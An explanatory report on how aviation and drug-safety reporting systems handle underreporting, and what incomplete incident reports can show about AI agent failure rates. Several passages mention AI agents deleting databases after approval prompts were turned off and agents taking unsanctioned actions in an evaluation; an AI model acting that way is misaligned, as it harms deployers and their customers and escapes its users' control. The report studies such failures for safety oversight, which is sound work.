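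In June 2026, ASRS received 11,992 reports and issued 35 alerts, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). In February, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, so reports rose 36% without an increase in alerts. The extra reports may have described hazards NASA already knew about, or the analysts may have had less time for each one.

Most reports reach NASA through an employer. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing with the White House budget office, NASA expected about 126,000 ASRS reports a year and expected airlines to forward 107,100 of them, or 85%, from their own reporting systems. NASA put the cost of processing at about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 per report.

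### What the reporter gets in return

The FAA treats a report as evidence of a "constructive attitude". If it learns from another source that the reporter broke a rule, it may still record a violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the person's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident, or conduct showing that the person isn't qualified or competent.
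- No FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

People who file a report can use the stamped strip to prove they did so. The FAA also can't use the report itself to punish anyone unless it concerns a crime or an accident, and NASA passes on those reports with the names attached.

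These terms can make reporting worthwhile for a purely self-interested pilot. NASA estimates that a report takes 30 minutes and values an airline pilot's time at $60 an hour, so a report costs the pilot $30. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 1% chance the FAA would otherwise discover the violation and impose a suspension that costs the pilot $10,000. Reporting would then save the pilot $100 on average, for a net gain of $70. In the earlier calculation, by contrast, the online shop lost £11,000 by reporting.

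The waiver described in the circular covers only the FAA's own penalties. It doesn't prevent an employer from dismissing the reporter or an injured passenger from suing. NASA gives some protection against both by removing the reporter's name, because nobody can then obtain it from NASA.

### Sharing the report with the employer and the regulator

The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which began at American Airlines in 1994, deals more directly with employees' fear of their employer. An airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union sign an agreement, and employees send their reports to the company. A committee with a representative from each party reviews every report and can recommend a response such as extra training. By March 2025, 262 operators were running 767 such programmes.

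If the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee's licence and the company doesn't discipline the employee for what they reported. The committee rejects reports that involve intentional rule-breaking, intentional disregard for safety, crime, substance abuse or deliberate falsification.

| | ASRS | ASAP |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Anyone | Employees of a participating company |
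| Who receives the report | NASA | The company, with a committee that includes the FAA |
| What protects the reporter | NASA removes the name, and the FAA waives its penalty | The FAA and the company agree not to punish the reporter |
| What the reporter may still face | A recorded violation, or discipline by the employer | Extra training |

A reporter has to trust NASA to hide their identity under the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and their employer to keep its promises under an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). Airlines can also forward ASAP reports to NASA.

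A developer at a large company who turned off an agent's approval prompts without asking has more use for ASAP-style protection, because their manager is the person they have to fear. The online shop's developer may be its whole technical department, and the shop has no union and nobody who could form a committee.

### Why more reports don't mean more danger

NASA warns against using ASRS reports to measure how often events occur. It receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude. NASA says these could be more than half of all such events or only a small fraction, because reporting is voluntary and some people are more aware of the system, or more willing to use it, than others. One area could appear to have more near collisions than another only because more of its pilots know about ASRS.

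News can also change what people report. Reports of pilots using the wrong runway jumped in 2006 after a fatal accident of that kind in Kentucky, according to *Aviation Safety* (2009), a review by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency. The jump probably came from more reporting rather than more errors. Similarly, one widely publicised deletion by an AI agent might prompt many users to report deletions by their own agents.

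The number of reports also depends on how much people fly. When the pandemic grounded much of the industry, ASRS reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020. This drop is very weak evidence that individual flights became safer.

The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs ASAP programmes for smaller operators. In its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, and violations fell from six to none. The foundation suggests that better safety and compliance, the end of winter weather, or a drop in reporting could each have contributed, so the decline may reflect fewer incidents, less reporting of them, or both.

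Voluntary reports can still show the minimum number of times a problem occurred. Between 1988 and 1994, ASRS received 34,404 reports of aircraft overshooting their assigned altitude. If the reports were accurate and described separate events, at least that many overshoots happened. NASA doesn't verify the reports, but its analysts try to combine multiple reports of the same event.

### The survey that tried to count everything

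In 1997, NASA began developing the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service, a telephone survey of randomly chosen pilots, to get the missing rates. Interviewers asked each pilot how many hours and flights they had flown in a recent period, and how many times they had experienced events such as bird strikes, engine failures and severe turbulence. Dividing the events by the hours gives a rate, which the voluntary reports can't provide because nobody knows how much flying they represent.

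To test pilots' recall, the researchers had five of them write down from memory every take-off and landing of the past four weeks and then check their answers against their logbooks. The survey's methodologist recommended asking about only the past week, but that would have required far more interviews to catch rare events. After further trials, the team settled on 60 days. In a field trial, 81% of pilots contacted by telephone took part, compared with 70% of those contacted by post. Interviewers completed 25,720 interviews with airline pilots before the survey stopped in December 2004.

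The sample was the main weakness. No complete list of airline pilots existed, so the team took the FAA's public register, from which pilots could remove their names, and filtered it for qualifications that airline pilots were likely to have. This left about 37,000 people out of an estimated 100,000 airline pilots, with captains and pilots of the largest aircraft overrepresented.

To protect the pilots' identities, interviewers didn't ask for the date of an event or the aircraft involved, so analysts also couldn't tell whether two pilots were describing the same event. If three crew members on one jet all reported the same bird strike, an analyst could mistakenly count three strikes. GAO describes a possible correction, counting each report as a third of a strike. But many pilots had flown several types of aircraft in the 60 days, and the survey didn't record which one hit the bird or how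 many crew were on board.

Changes in the rates of the rarest events would have been hard to detect even with a perfect sample. The team calculated that with 8,000 interviews a year it could reliably detect a 20% change in the rates of about half the main safety events. One statistician who had worked with the team said that detecting changes in something as rare as complete engine failure would take about 40,000 pilots.

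In October 2007, the Associated Press, citing an unnamed person familiar with the results, reported that pilots in the survey had described at least twice as many bird strikes, near collisions and runway incursions as other government systems recorded. If correct, this would be a rare direct measurement of underreporting, but GAO found in 2009 that nobody had fully analysed the data or compared them properly with other sources. Some of the difference could have come from several pilots reporting the same event.

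The Associated Press had asked for the data under freedom of information law, and NASA had refused. One of NASA's reasons was that the data were sensitive and related to safety, according to NASA Office of Inspector General's *Final Memorandum on the Review of the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2008). Another, the Associated Press reported, was that publication could damage public confidence in the airlines. NASA later raised a stronger objection, that someone might identify individual pilots by combining the answers with other records. GAO shared the concern but thought this unlikely, and noted that other agencies let approved researchers use very sensitive data under strict conditions.

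Congress held hearings, and an outside committee from the National Research Council eventually examined the survey, though it received only redacted data. Wood (2009), in *Safety survey yields unreliable data*, reported the committee's conclusion that nobody should use the results to measure rates or trends in aviation safety. The committee was criticising this particular survey, and the National Research Council also said that surveys can produce valid rates for events like bird strikes. GAO called the project a successful proof of concept with fixable faults.

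Nobody fixed these problems. The FAA, which NASA had expected to be a main user of the results, doubted the survey from early on and asked for extensive changes to the questions. NASA rejected most of the changes because new questions would have made it impossible to follow trends. In January 2007, NASA handed an online version to the main pilots' union, which never fully put it into use. The organisers of a future survey of agent deployers could avoid this by agreeing in advance who will analyse the answers, who may see them and what decisions they will inform.

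### Warnings that nobody acted on

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. In March, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, published figures on earlier close calls. Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

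The airport had 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings in that period, so the 85 closest cases amount to about one in every 11,000. Unlike the ASRS reports, these figures don't depend on anyone volunteering, and the total amount of flying is known. The FAA had the data before the collision but restricted helicopter flights near the airport only afterward.

A similar warning may be going unheeded at Teterboro Airport in New Jersey. In a report that NASA published in August 2026, an air traffic controller describes a jet approaching the airport on a collision course with a small aircraft that wasn't in contact with the controller. The controller begs for a change to the rules there and writes that controllers have been "screaming about this for years". This is one person's account, and NASA hasn't verified it.

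A warning about an agent has to reach someone who can change the product or the settings. After Jason Lemkin lost his database, Replit began separating test data from live data, which protected its other users too. Nobody has comparable control over a failure that involves one company's model, another company's database tool and a deployer's own instructions.

### How agent deployers differ from pilots

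The FAA can offer to waive a penalty because it can impose one, but the shop's developer has no licence that a regulator could revoke. Deployers are more afraid of lawsuits, lost customers and losing access to the agent, and an aviation-style waiver would not protect them from any of these. Sending reports to a neutral body that deletes names could still help, particularly if deployers worry that the provider will restrict their accounts.

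The FAA's conditions would also exclude many of the most important agent failures. A developer who turns off approval prompts does so deliberately, even if they don't intend the deletion that follows. The shop's lost orders would arguably count as an accident, since the harm has already happened. If the rules were copied directly, they would protect someone who reported a near miss with the default settings but might not protect the developer who unlocked the agent and lost the orders.

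Pilots are also in a much better position than deployers to know what happened. They are trained to recognise danger, they are usually in the aircraft when something goes wrong, and a serious mistake could kill them. A deployer often isn't watching when an agent fails. The aviation programmes mostly make people who know about a problem more likely to report it, so copying them would do little about agent failures that nobody notices or traces.

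ASRS can destroy its original reports because a pilot's description is often enough to identify a hazard. Investigating an agent's behaviour usually requires the logs as well. An equivalent system for agents would have to obtain the relevant records before deleting the deployer's name, and then remove customers' details from them. This would cost much more than $24 a report.

Pilots are easier to reach because most of those who report work for airlines with their own reporting systems. Large companies that run agents could build similar systems, but the shop has none. A big employer isn't essential for reporting, since private and other general aviation pilots sent 1,896 of the ASRS reports in June 2026, or 16%. But those pilots have licences to protect, and their training introduces them to the rules.

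However, deployers may be easier to find for a survey than airline pilots were. A provider has a list of its account holders and knows how many sessions each has run, so it could survey a random sample without relying on a register that omits most of the people it wants to reach. The survey would miss anyone running a model on their own hardware and every failure that nobody noticed. The provider would also have to convince customers that they wouldn't lose access for answering honestly about an unlocked agent.

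## What does the reporting of drug side effects show?

Medicine, like aviation, relies on voluntary reports, but medical researchers have also looked for side effects that nobody reported. They have searched hospital records, questioned doctors and telephoned patients, then checked how many of the cases they found had reached the authorities. Drug regulators also use a simple calculation that can reveal a dangerous drug from incomplete reports, even if they don't know how many people took it.

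### Who reports, and who has to

A patient in Germany who develops a rash after starting a new medicine can tell her doctor, the manufacturer or the regulator. As Leitzen, Dubrall and colleagues (2021) explain in *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, German doctors have a professional duty to report side effects to bodies such as the German Medical Association's drug commission. The commission forwards the report to one of two national regulators, which sends it to EudraVigilance, the European Medicines Agency's database. A manufacturer that receives a report from a patient or doctor must also pass it on.

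The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the US, says doctors and patients report side effects voluntarily, but manufacturers must forward the reports they receive to the agency. A patient who tells the manufacturer therefore doesn't also need to tell the FDA. The agency may respond to reports by changing a drug's label, restricting its use, warning the public or, in rare cases, removing the drug from the market, according to its *MedWatch, Your Report Can Make a Difference*.

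When the FDA launched a single reporting database in March 2026, it said its seven older databases had received about 6 million reports a year, on products ranging from vaccines to animal food.

### How many side effects go unreported

The usual estimate of how many side effects go unreported comes from *Under-reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers had collected side effects intensively in a setting such as a hospital or general practice. Hazell and Shakir treated the number collected as the true total and calculated the percentage that never reached a local, regional or national reporting system. The median across the studies was 94%.

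Half of the studies estimated that between 82% and 98% of side effects went unreported, while a quarter gave lower figures and a quarter gave higher ones. The differences within that range matter a great deal when estimating the number of side effects from the number of reports. If a database holds 100 reports, 82% underreporting implies about 560 side effects and 98% implies 5,000.

Doctors report serious side effects somewhat more often in some settings. In general practice, the median share that went unreported fell from 95% for all side effects to 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, it was still 95% for serious ones. In a further 19 studies of particular drugs known to cause particular serious reactions, the median was 85%.

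The count used as the true number of cases can also be wrong. *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared British hospital records of 20 types of reaction with reports to the UK regulator of the same types. The number of reports ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of hospital cases. A figure above 100% means that some cases were missing from the hospital records too.

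Even potentially fatal drug reactions can go largely unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a rare reaction, usually to a drug, in which large areas of skin blister and peel off. Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions*, found that Canada's monitoring programme had received 25 reports of it between 1995 and 2000. Hospital discharge records suggested there were 674 cases, so doctors and others had reported only about 4%.

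The figure of 674 cases is an estimate, and probably too high. Hospitals had recorded 4,349 admissions under a code that also covers milder conditions, and the researchers assumed that 15.5% of these were toxic epidermal necrolysis. The rates they cite, 0.4 to 1.3 cases per million people each year, would mean roughly 70 to 230 cases over six years among Canada's 30 million or so people. Burn centres said they had treated 250 patients, and even by that safer count, only 10% of cases of this life-threatening reaction were reported.

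Aung, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, cite an Australian hospital that did far better, submitting reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. A hospital that studies its own reporting probably takes more care over it than most. But the contrast with Canada shows that the reporting rate for severe reactions can be low or high, depending on who treats the patient.

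### Why doctors and patients stay silent

In 1976, the researcher Inman listed "seven deadly sins" that keep doctors from reporting side effects. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) used an expanded version of his list to sort the reasons found in 65 studies. Its headline percentages are easy to misread because they give the share of studies in which a reason appeared, not the share of people who gave it. Ignorance appeared in 86% of the studies, but on average only 38% of the people questioned in those studies gave it as a reason.

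| Reason for not reporting | Studies that found it | Average share of respondents in those studies |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what to report, or how | 86% | 38% |
| Lack of time, interest or motivation | 85% | 33% |
| Reluctance to report a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
| Belief that nobody can tell whether the drug was responsible | 34% | 34% |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |
| Belief that one case adds nothing to medical knowledge | 28% | 24% |

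Two of these reasons stem from doubt about the cause. A doctor whose patient takes six medicines and develops liver failure often can't tell which medicine caused it, or whether any did. Reporting systems therefore ask for suspicions, but many doctors wait for certainty they never get. A developer who finds customers' orders missing and suspects the agent faces much the same doubt.

The belief that one report makes no difference is wrong for rare reactions. Canada had 25 reports of toxic epidermal necrolysis in six years, so one more would have increased the total by 4%. The belief may be true of a headache after a common painkiller.

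Fear of a lawsuit comes fairly low in the table, but doctors can usually blame the drug, while a deployer who unlocked an agent may have to explain their own settings. None of the 65 studies described the people who didn't answer. People who ignore questionnaires may well ignore reporting forms too, so the true share who don't report for lack of time or interest may be higher.

Some health professionals don't recognise side effects. Sandberg, Salminen and colleagues surveyed 132 health professionals for *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* (2022), and 38% admitted that they had not always reported the reactions they suspected. Of the 55 who had never reported a reaction, 43 said they would have done so if they had come across a suspected one. García-Abeijon and colleagues attribute 3.5% to 10% of hospital admissions to side effects, so some of those 43 had probably seen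 one without recognising it.

Patients give similar reasons. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, found only 13 studies on the subject. In ten of them, patients didn't recognise a side effect or didn't know that they could report it. Others thought that reporting was the doctor's job, or saw no point once they had recovered or stopped taking the medicine. A shop might likewise see no point in reporting an incident once it has restored its orders from a backup.

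Training helps, but García-Abeijon and colleagues note that the improvement fades. They found much the same attitudes as in their previous review in 2009.

### How a new rule doubled Germany's reports

Changing the rules can increase reporting much faster than changing attitudes. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* (Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues, 2026) analyses 407,882 German reports from 2012 to 2021. It divides each year's reports by the number of patients with at least one outpatient prescription, so that changes in the number of people taking medicine don't distort the trend.

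Reports rose from 5.6 for every 10,000 such patients in 2017 to 12.3 in 2018. This increase does not by itself mean that German medicines became more than twice as harmful within a year.

The most likely explanation is that, from November 2017, manufacturers had to send EudraVigilance reports of non-serious side effects as well as serious ones. Non-serious reports rose from about 4,800 in 2012 to about 52,300 in 2020, and most of the growth came from patients. The rate for serious side effects stayed between 2.9 and 3.4 over the same period. Manufacturers had probably been receiving many of the non-serious reports before they had to forward them.

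The rule therefore led to many more reports of dizziness and nausea, but hardly any more of the reactions that kill people or put them in hospital. Dubrall and colleagues don't know how many serious side effects went unreported in any of these years, and, like NASA, they warn against using voluntary reports to work out how often events occur.

As in aviation, publicity can change the number of reports. Dubrall and colleagues mention media coverage and warning letters to doctors as possible triggers for reports, though they did not measure the effect of either. Attention to one product may also reduce reports about others. Doctors' reports about ordinary drugs declined in 2021, and one suggested reason is that busy doctors gave priority to reactions to the new COVID-19 vaccines. Similarly, news of a dramatic database deletion by an AI agent might lead users to pay less attention to leaks.

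### Finding a signal without knowing how many people took the drug

Regulators look for a signal, a pattern in the reports suggesting that a drug may cause a particular reaction. They often don't know how many people took the drug or what share of reactions was reported, so they can't calculate the risk. But they can check whether one reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug.

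Take an invented drug, X, and a database of 101,000 reports:

| | Liver failure | Any other reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Reports about drug X | a = 40 | b = 960 |
| Reports about all other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 |

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares the odds that a report about X concerns liver failure with the same odds for all other drugs:

ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = (40/960) / (1,000/99,000) ≈ 4.1

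A ratio of 1 would mean that liver failure makes up the same share of reports about X as of other reports. A ratio of 4.1 means that its share is much larger among reports about X, so somebody should investigate.

Chance could produce a high ratio when there are few reports. Analysts usually calculate a 95% confidence interval as well:

exp( ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) )

For drug X, the interval runs from about 3.0 to 5.7, well above 1. With only 4 reports of liver failure and 96 of other reactions, the ratio would be the same, but the interval would run from 1.5 to 11. A few more reports would narrow it considerably, regardless of what doctors believe about the value of a single case.

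The calculation copes with some kinds of underreporting because they cancel out. Each number in the table is the true number of reactions multiplied by the chance that somebody reports them. If those chances are rₐ, r_b, r_c and r_d, then:

reported ROR = true ratio × (rₐ × r_d) / (r_b × r_c)

Suppose doctors are half as likely to report any reaction to X as the same reaction to another drug. This halves both rₐ and r_b, so the ratio stays the same. It also stays the same if doctors are five times as likely to report liver failure as a headache, provided this is true for every drug. The ratio is distorted when something affects how likely doctors are to report a particular reaction to a particular drug.

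| What changes | New figures | ROR |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many people take X | a = 80, b = 1,920 | 4.1 |
| A new rule brings in ten times as many reports of other reactions, for all drugs | b = 9,600, d = 990,000 | 4.1 |
| News coverage triples reports of liver failure after taking X | a = 120 | 12.4 |
| Another drug produces 3,000 extra reports of liver failure | c = 4,000 | 1.0 |
| X causes half as many other reactions | b = 480 | 8.3 |

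The second row resembles what happened in Germany. Dubrall and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which the extra non-serious reports in EudraVigilance did not make signal detection less efficient, but they want newer evidence because patients have kept reporting at a high rate.

In the fourth row, a scandal about a different drug completely hides the problem with X. In the last row, X looks twice as bad even though it has become safer, because the ratio only compares reactions with one another and doesn't measure how many of the people taking X suffer liver failure. The ratio also doesn't correct for the kind of patient who takes the drug. If doctors mainly prescribe X to people whose livers are already failing, the ratio will be high even if the drug is harmless.

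A high ratio is therefore a reason to look more closely, but regulators need other evidence before they can say that a drug caused the reported effect.

### Looking for side effects instead of waiting for reports

Active surveillance can provide some of that evidence. Researchers pick a defined group of people and search their medical records or question them, whether or not anyone has complained.

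Suppose a health insurer has records of 100,000 people who took drug X and 100,000 similar people who took an older drug for the same condition. If 60 of the first group and 20 of the second went into hospital with liver failure, the rates are 6 and 2 per 10,000. A doctor can use these rates to decide what to prescribe, but a reporting odds ratio can't provide them. Searching the records also finds patients whose doctors never suspected the drug.

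Records may also omit mild reactions, and a diagnostic code can be too broad, as it was in Canada. The two groups may differ in ways that the records don't show.

Questioning patients directly picks up milder side effects. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) describes a Mexican manufacturer's follow-up of 246 patients in Peru who used its glaucoma eye drops. Callers phoned each patient after 5, 30 and 60 days and found 94 side effects. The company had received only 75 voluntary reports in five and a half years of sales across 13 countries, which totalled about 195 million daily doses.

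Per dose, the phone calls found roughly 17,000 times as many side effects. The comparison exaggerates the problem, since it assumes people used every dose the company sold. All 94 side effects were also mild, and 76 were eye irritation, which the product information already mentions. Few people would report eye irritation, and a regulator would learn little from the reports.

The voluntary reports covered 36 kinds of reaction, compared with 11 from the phone calls, and a quarter of the reports described a reaction that the product information didn't list. The phone survey was too small to find such reactions reliably, because a reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 78% chance of not appearing among 246 patients. Voluntary reports are better for discovering rare or unexpected problems, but active surveillance gives a better measure of how common they are.

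### How agents differ from drugs

A drug has a name, a dose and a fixed composition, so an analyst can group a thousand doctors' reports of reactions to the same 20 mg tablet. An analyst learns much less from an agent's name, because deployers can configure the same agent differently. One shop might give its coding agent a test key and require it to ask before every command, while another gives the same agent a live key and approves everything in advance.

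If an analyst used a separate row for each configuration, each row would have few reports. Four versions of a model, three approval settings, two kinds of credential and five common sets of tools make 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 120 combinations, so 600 reports spread evenly would leave five in each. Grouping configurations more broadly, for example by whether the agent had a live key, would put more reports in each row but combine agents with very different tools and instructions.

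In practice, many reports wouldn't fit into any row. Only 12% of the disclosures in Manifold Security's ledger named the exact model and version. Incomplete reports are a problem in medicine too, even though drugs are standardised. Aung and colleagues cite a Brazilian study in which 4.4% of 999 reports contained enough detail to judge whether the drug had caused the reaction.

Agents also change faster than drugs. A tablet can stay the same for decades while reports about it build up. If a provider replaced its model every 60 days and the median time to disclosure were 70 days, as in Manifold's ledger, at least half of the disclosures would concern a version it had already replaced. A warning could still be useful if the next version shared the fault, but somebody would have to test that.

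A drug's side effects nearly always fall on the person who took it. That person feels ill, knows what they took, and may see a doctor who has a professional duty to report. The shop's customers may know nothing about its agent, and no professional with a similar duty examines them. A database of agent failures would therefore probably miss much more of the harm to outsiders than of the harm to deployers. The reporting odds ratio can't correct for this if some agents are more likely than others to harm outsiders. It would also be distorted in a comparison of locked and unlocked agents if unlocking made deployers hide some failures more than others.

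The 94% figure is a poor guide to how often agent failures go unreported. It comes from reporting systems that have official forms, trained reporters and manufacturers with legal duties, most of which agent deployers lack. This suggests that agent failures could be underreported even more. But some failures, such as a deleted database, are much easier to notice than a slightly raised liver enzyme, so those could be underreported less.

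Failure rates are easier to measure for agents than for drugs in two ways. A provider that runs its own agent product can count sessions exactly, whereas even Dubrall and colleagues knew only how many patients had a prescription, not how many took the medicine. An investigator with the shop's settings and the same version of the model can also run the agent a thousand times on a copy of the database, whereas it would be unethical to give a patient a suspect drug a thousand times to see what happens. If the agent deletes the orders in 30 of those runs, the investigator has measured a failure rate of 3% for that task and configuration without waiting for anyone to report an incident.

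Active surveillance might work for agents too. A company that hosts databases could count how often customers restore a backup within a day of an agent connecting, much as researchers search hospital records for a diagnostic code. People restore backups for many other reasons, so the company would have to check a sample of cases by hand. The count would also miss leaks, because restoring a backup doesn't undo a leak.

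## What can incomplete reports show about how far an agent can be trusted?

Anyone deciding how far to trust an agent would like to know how often it fails. Usually they know only which failures other people have reported, and a particular agent may have no reports at all. This could mean that the agent works well, or that people don't report its failures.

### What silence is worth

Surgeons face a similar problem when a new operation has gone well every time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a rule for this situation. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, where n is more than 30, the true risk could still be as high as 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a particular complication can't rule out a 1% risk of it.

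For agents, the rule has to allow for unreported failures. Suppose an agent fails at a rate λ per session, and people report each failure independently with probability r, the chance that it gets through all four steps from record to report. The chance that N sessions produce no reports is about e^(−λrN), which drops to 5% when λrN reaches 3. Zero reports therefore give a 95% upper bound of:

λ ≈ 3/(rN)

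In an invented example, an agent has 10,000 sessions and no reported failures. If people report every failure (r = 1), the bound is 0.03%, or about 3 failures. If they report one in twenty (r = 0.05), the bound rises to 0.6%, so the absence of reports is compatible with about 60 failures.

Treating an upper bound as an estimate can lead to odd choices. Suppose an old agent has failed 20 times in 10,000 sessions, a rate of 0.2%, while a new one has never failed in 1,000. Even with perfect reporting, the rule of three gives the new agent an upper bound of 0.3%, so a buyer who compared 0.3% with 0.2% would pick the agent with 20 failures. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule of three to compare options can produce incoherent assessments like this. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends starting from everything already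 known about the risk, because a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when people use it in further calculations.

A buyer can also ask how much more likely a good agent is than a bad one to have no reported incidents. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a bad agent would fail 5 times on average in 10,000 sessions and a good one 0.5 times.

| | r = 1 | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no reports from the bad agent | 0.7% | 78% |
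| Chance of no reports from the good agent | 61% | 98% |
| Odds in favour of the good agent | About 90 to 1 | About 1.25 to 1 |

A buyer who initially thought the two agents equally likely would be 99% sure of having the good one if people reported every incident. At r = 0.05, the buyer would be only 56% sure, barely above the initial 50%.

More sessions can make up for a low reporting rate r. With r = 0.05, a clean record over 200,000 sessions would bring the odds back to 90 to 1. But this only works if r is known and applies to every failure. Suppose there is a 20% chance that nobody would ever report the failure, perhaps because it is a leak that leaves no trace. Even a bad agent would then have at least a 20% chance of a clean record, however long it runs, so the odds in favour of the good agent can never exceed 5 to 1.

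The sessions may also be too alike. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calculates the minimum confidence that failure-free operation can justify in a self-driving car's safety software. If the outcome of one decision may depend on the outcome of the last, this minimum rises at first and then falls as the failure-free run grows longer. Even unreliable software can run for a very long time without failing if conditions stay easy. If the online shop's agent has edited product descriptions 10,000 times without trouble, the shop has learned little about how the agent would handle the live database.

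### Silent months on California's roads

Self-driving cars offer a rare way to check what a lack of incident reports means. California requires companies testing them on public roads to report any collision within ten days and the number of miles driven each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on press coverage.

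The database had no incidents in 46 of the months compared, although companies reportedly told California about at least one collision in every month. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting didn't produce a statistically significant correlation either.

The comparison isn't exact. The database includes incidents outside California, and journalists have little reason to cover minor collisions. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. It gives the overlap as 85 months, but its dates span 74, and elsewhere it gives a range of 0 to 22 collisions a month. The number of months in which the database recorded nothing is therefore uncertain. But the database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, so it clearly missed many.

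A month without press reports of agent failures is probably even weaker evidence that nothing went wrong than a month without press reports of self-driving car crashes. Reporters follow self-driving cars closely and the crashes happen in public, whereas people outside a small company usually don't see its agent fail.

### Why unlocked agents can look safer

Comparing two settings is harder than judging one agent, because the setting can affect reporting as well as failures. Deployers who turn off approval prompts lose a chance to notice bad commands and may have more reason to hide the results. As a hypothetical example, suppose agents without approval prompts fail three times as often as agents with them, but each of their failures is a fifth as likely to be reported. Their reported failure rate would then be 40% lower than that of agents with prompts.

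| | Locked | Unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures | 20 | 60 |
| Reporting probability | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Expected reports | 5 | 3 |

Per session, the unlocked agents produce 0.6 times as many reports (3 × 1/5), so they appear safer. With ten times as much data, the analyst would have 30 reports from the unlocked agents against 50 from the others, and would be more confident in the wrong answer.

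In this example, unlocked agents will appear safer if their failures are less than a third as likely to be reported as those of other agents. The bias would run the other way if people who unlock agents were more willing to report failures.

An analyst who doesn't know the reporting probabilities can still work out how much they matter. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends calculating bounds that widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. Suppose the analyst has only the 5 reports for locked agents and the 3 for unlocked ones, and believes each reporting probability is between 0.05 and 0.5. The locked agents then had between 10 and 100 failures, and the unlocked ones between 6 and 60. Unlocked agents could fail anywhere from 0.06 to 6 times as often as locked ones, so the analyst can't tell from the reports which setting is safer.

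### Harm and autonomy in the Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry appears to provide evidence that autonomy is dangerous. Among its 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 8% of those for assistants involved real harm, compared with 54% of those for fully autonomous systems. The last column of the table combines attacks in the wild and failures with no attacker.

| Autonomy shown in the event | Records | Real harm | Attacks in the wild and failures with no attacker |
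|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) |
| Needs approval | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 (24%) | 52 (31%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 (54%) | 33 (56%) |

These are percentages of published records, not of sessions. Kumar and colleagues say that the rise in harm doesn't show an effect of autonomy, because the kind of record also changes with autonomy. About 92% of the records on assistants are responsible disclosures of weaknesses or researchers' demonstrations, which almost never harm anyone, compared with 44% for fully autonomous systems. The differences in the harm column therefore mostly reflect the mix of records shown in the last column.

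Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for the full catalogue of 487 records, giving every level of autonomy the same mix of record types. The shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, which don't rise steadily with autonomy. They don't rely on these figures either, because some of the groups used to calculate them contain only one or two records.

The registry also doesn't record how much people used each kind of system, and it has no pairs of similar systems that differ only in autonomy. Kumar and colleagues add that effective controls seldom appear in public reports. So the registry can't show that autonomy is harmless or how dangerous it is.

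### Counting use and auditing a sample

Incident counts can change because people use an agent more or less, so dividing them by usage removes one reason they can mislead. The number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database stayed roughly flat between December 2020 and November 2024. Abraham and colleagues divided that number by the miles driven in California and found a falling rate, though the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.274).

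Counts of both failures and total runs are rare for agents. Lemieux and Abouzeid found only one, from a UK AI Security Institute evaluation, among the 2026 incidents they analysed. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the evaluation's 122 runs, or about 8%. This gives a failure rate, but only for agents attempting cybersecurity tasks with open internet access and reduced safeguards. By contrast, OpenAI has warned that its own published cases shouldn't be taken to show how often misalignment occurs.

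Dividing the number of reports by the number of sessions gives λr, the rate of reported failures. Separating the failure rate λ from the fraction of failures reported, r, requires an estimate of r. The most direct way to get one is to audit a random sample of sessions, a form of active surveillance.

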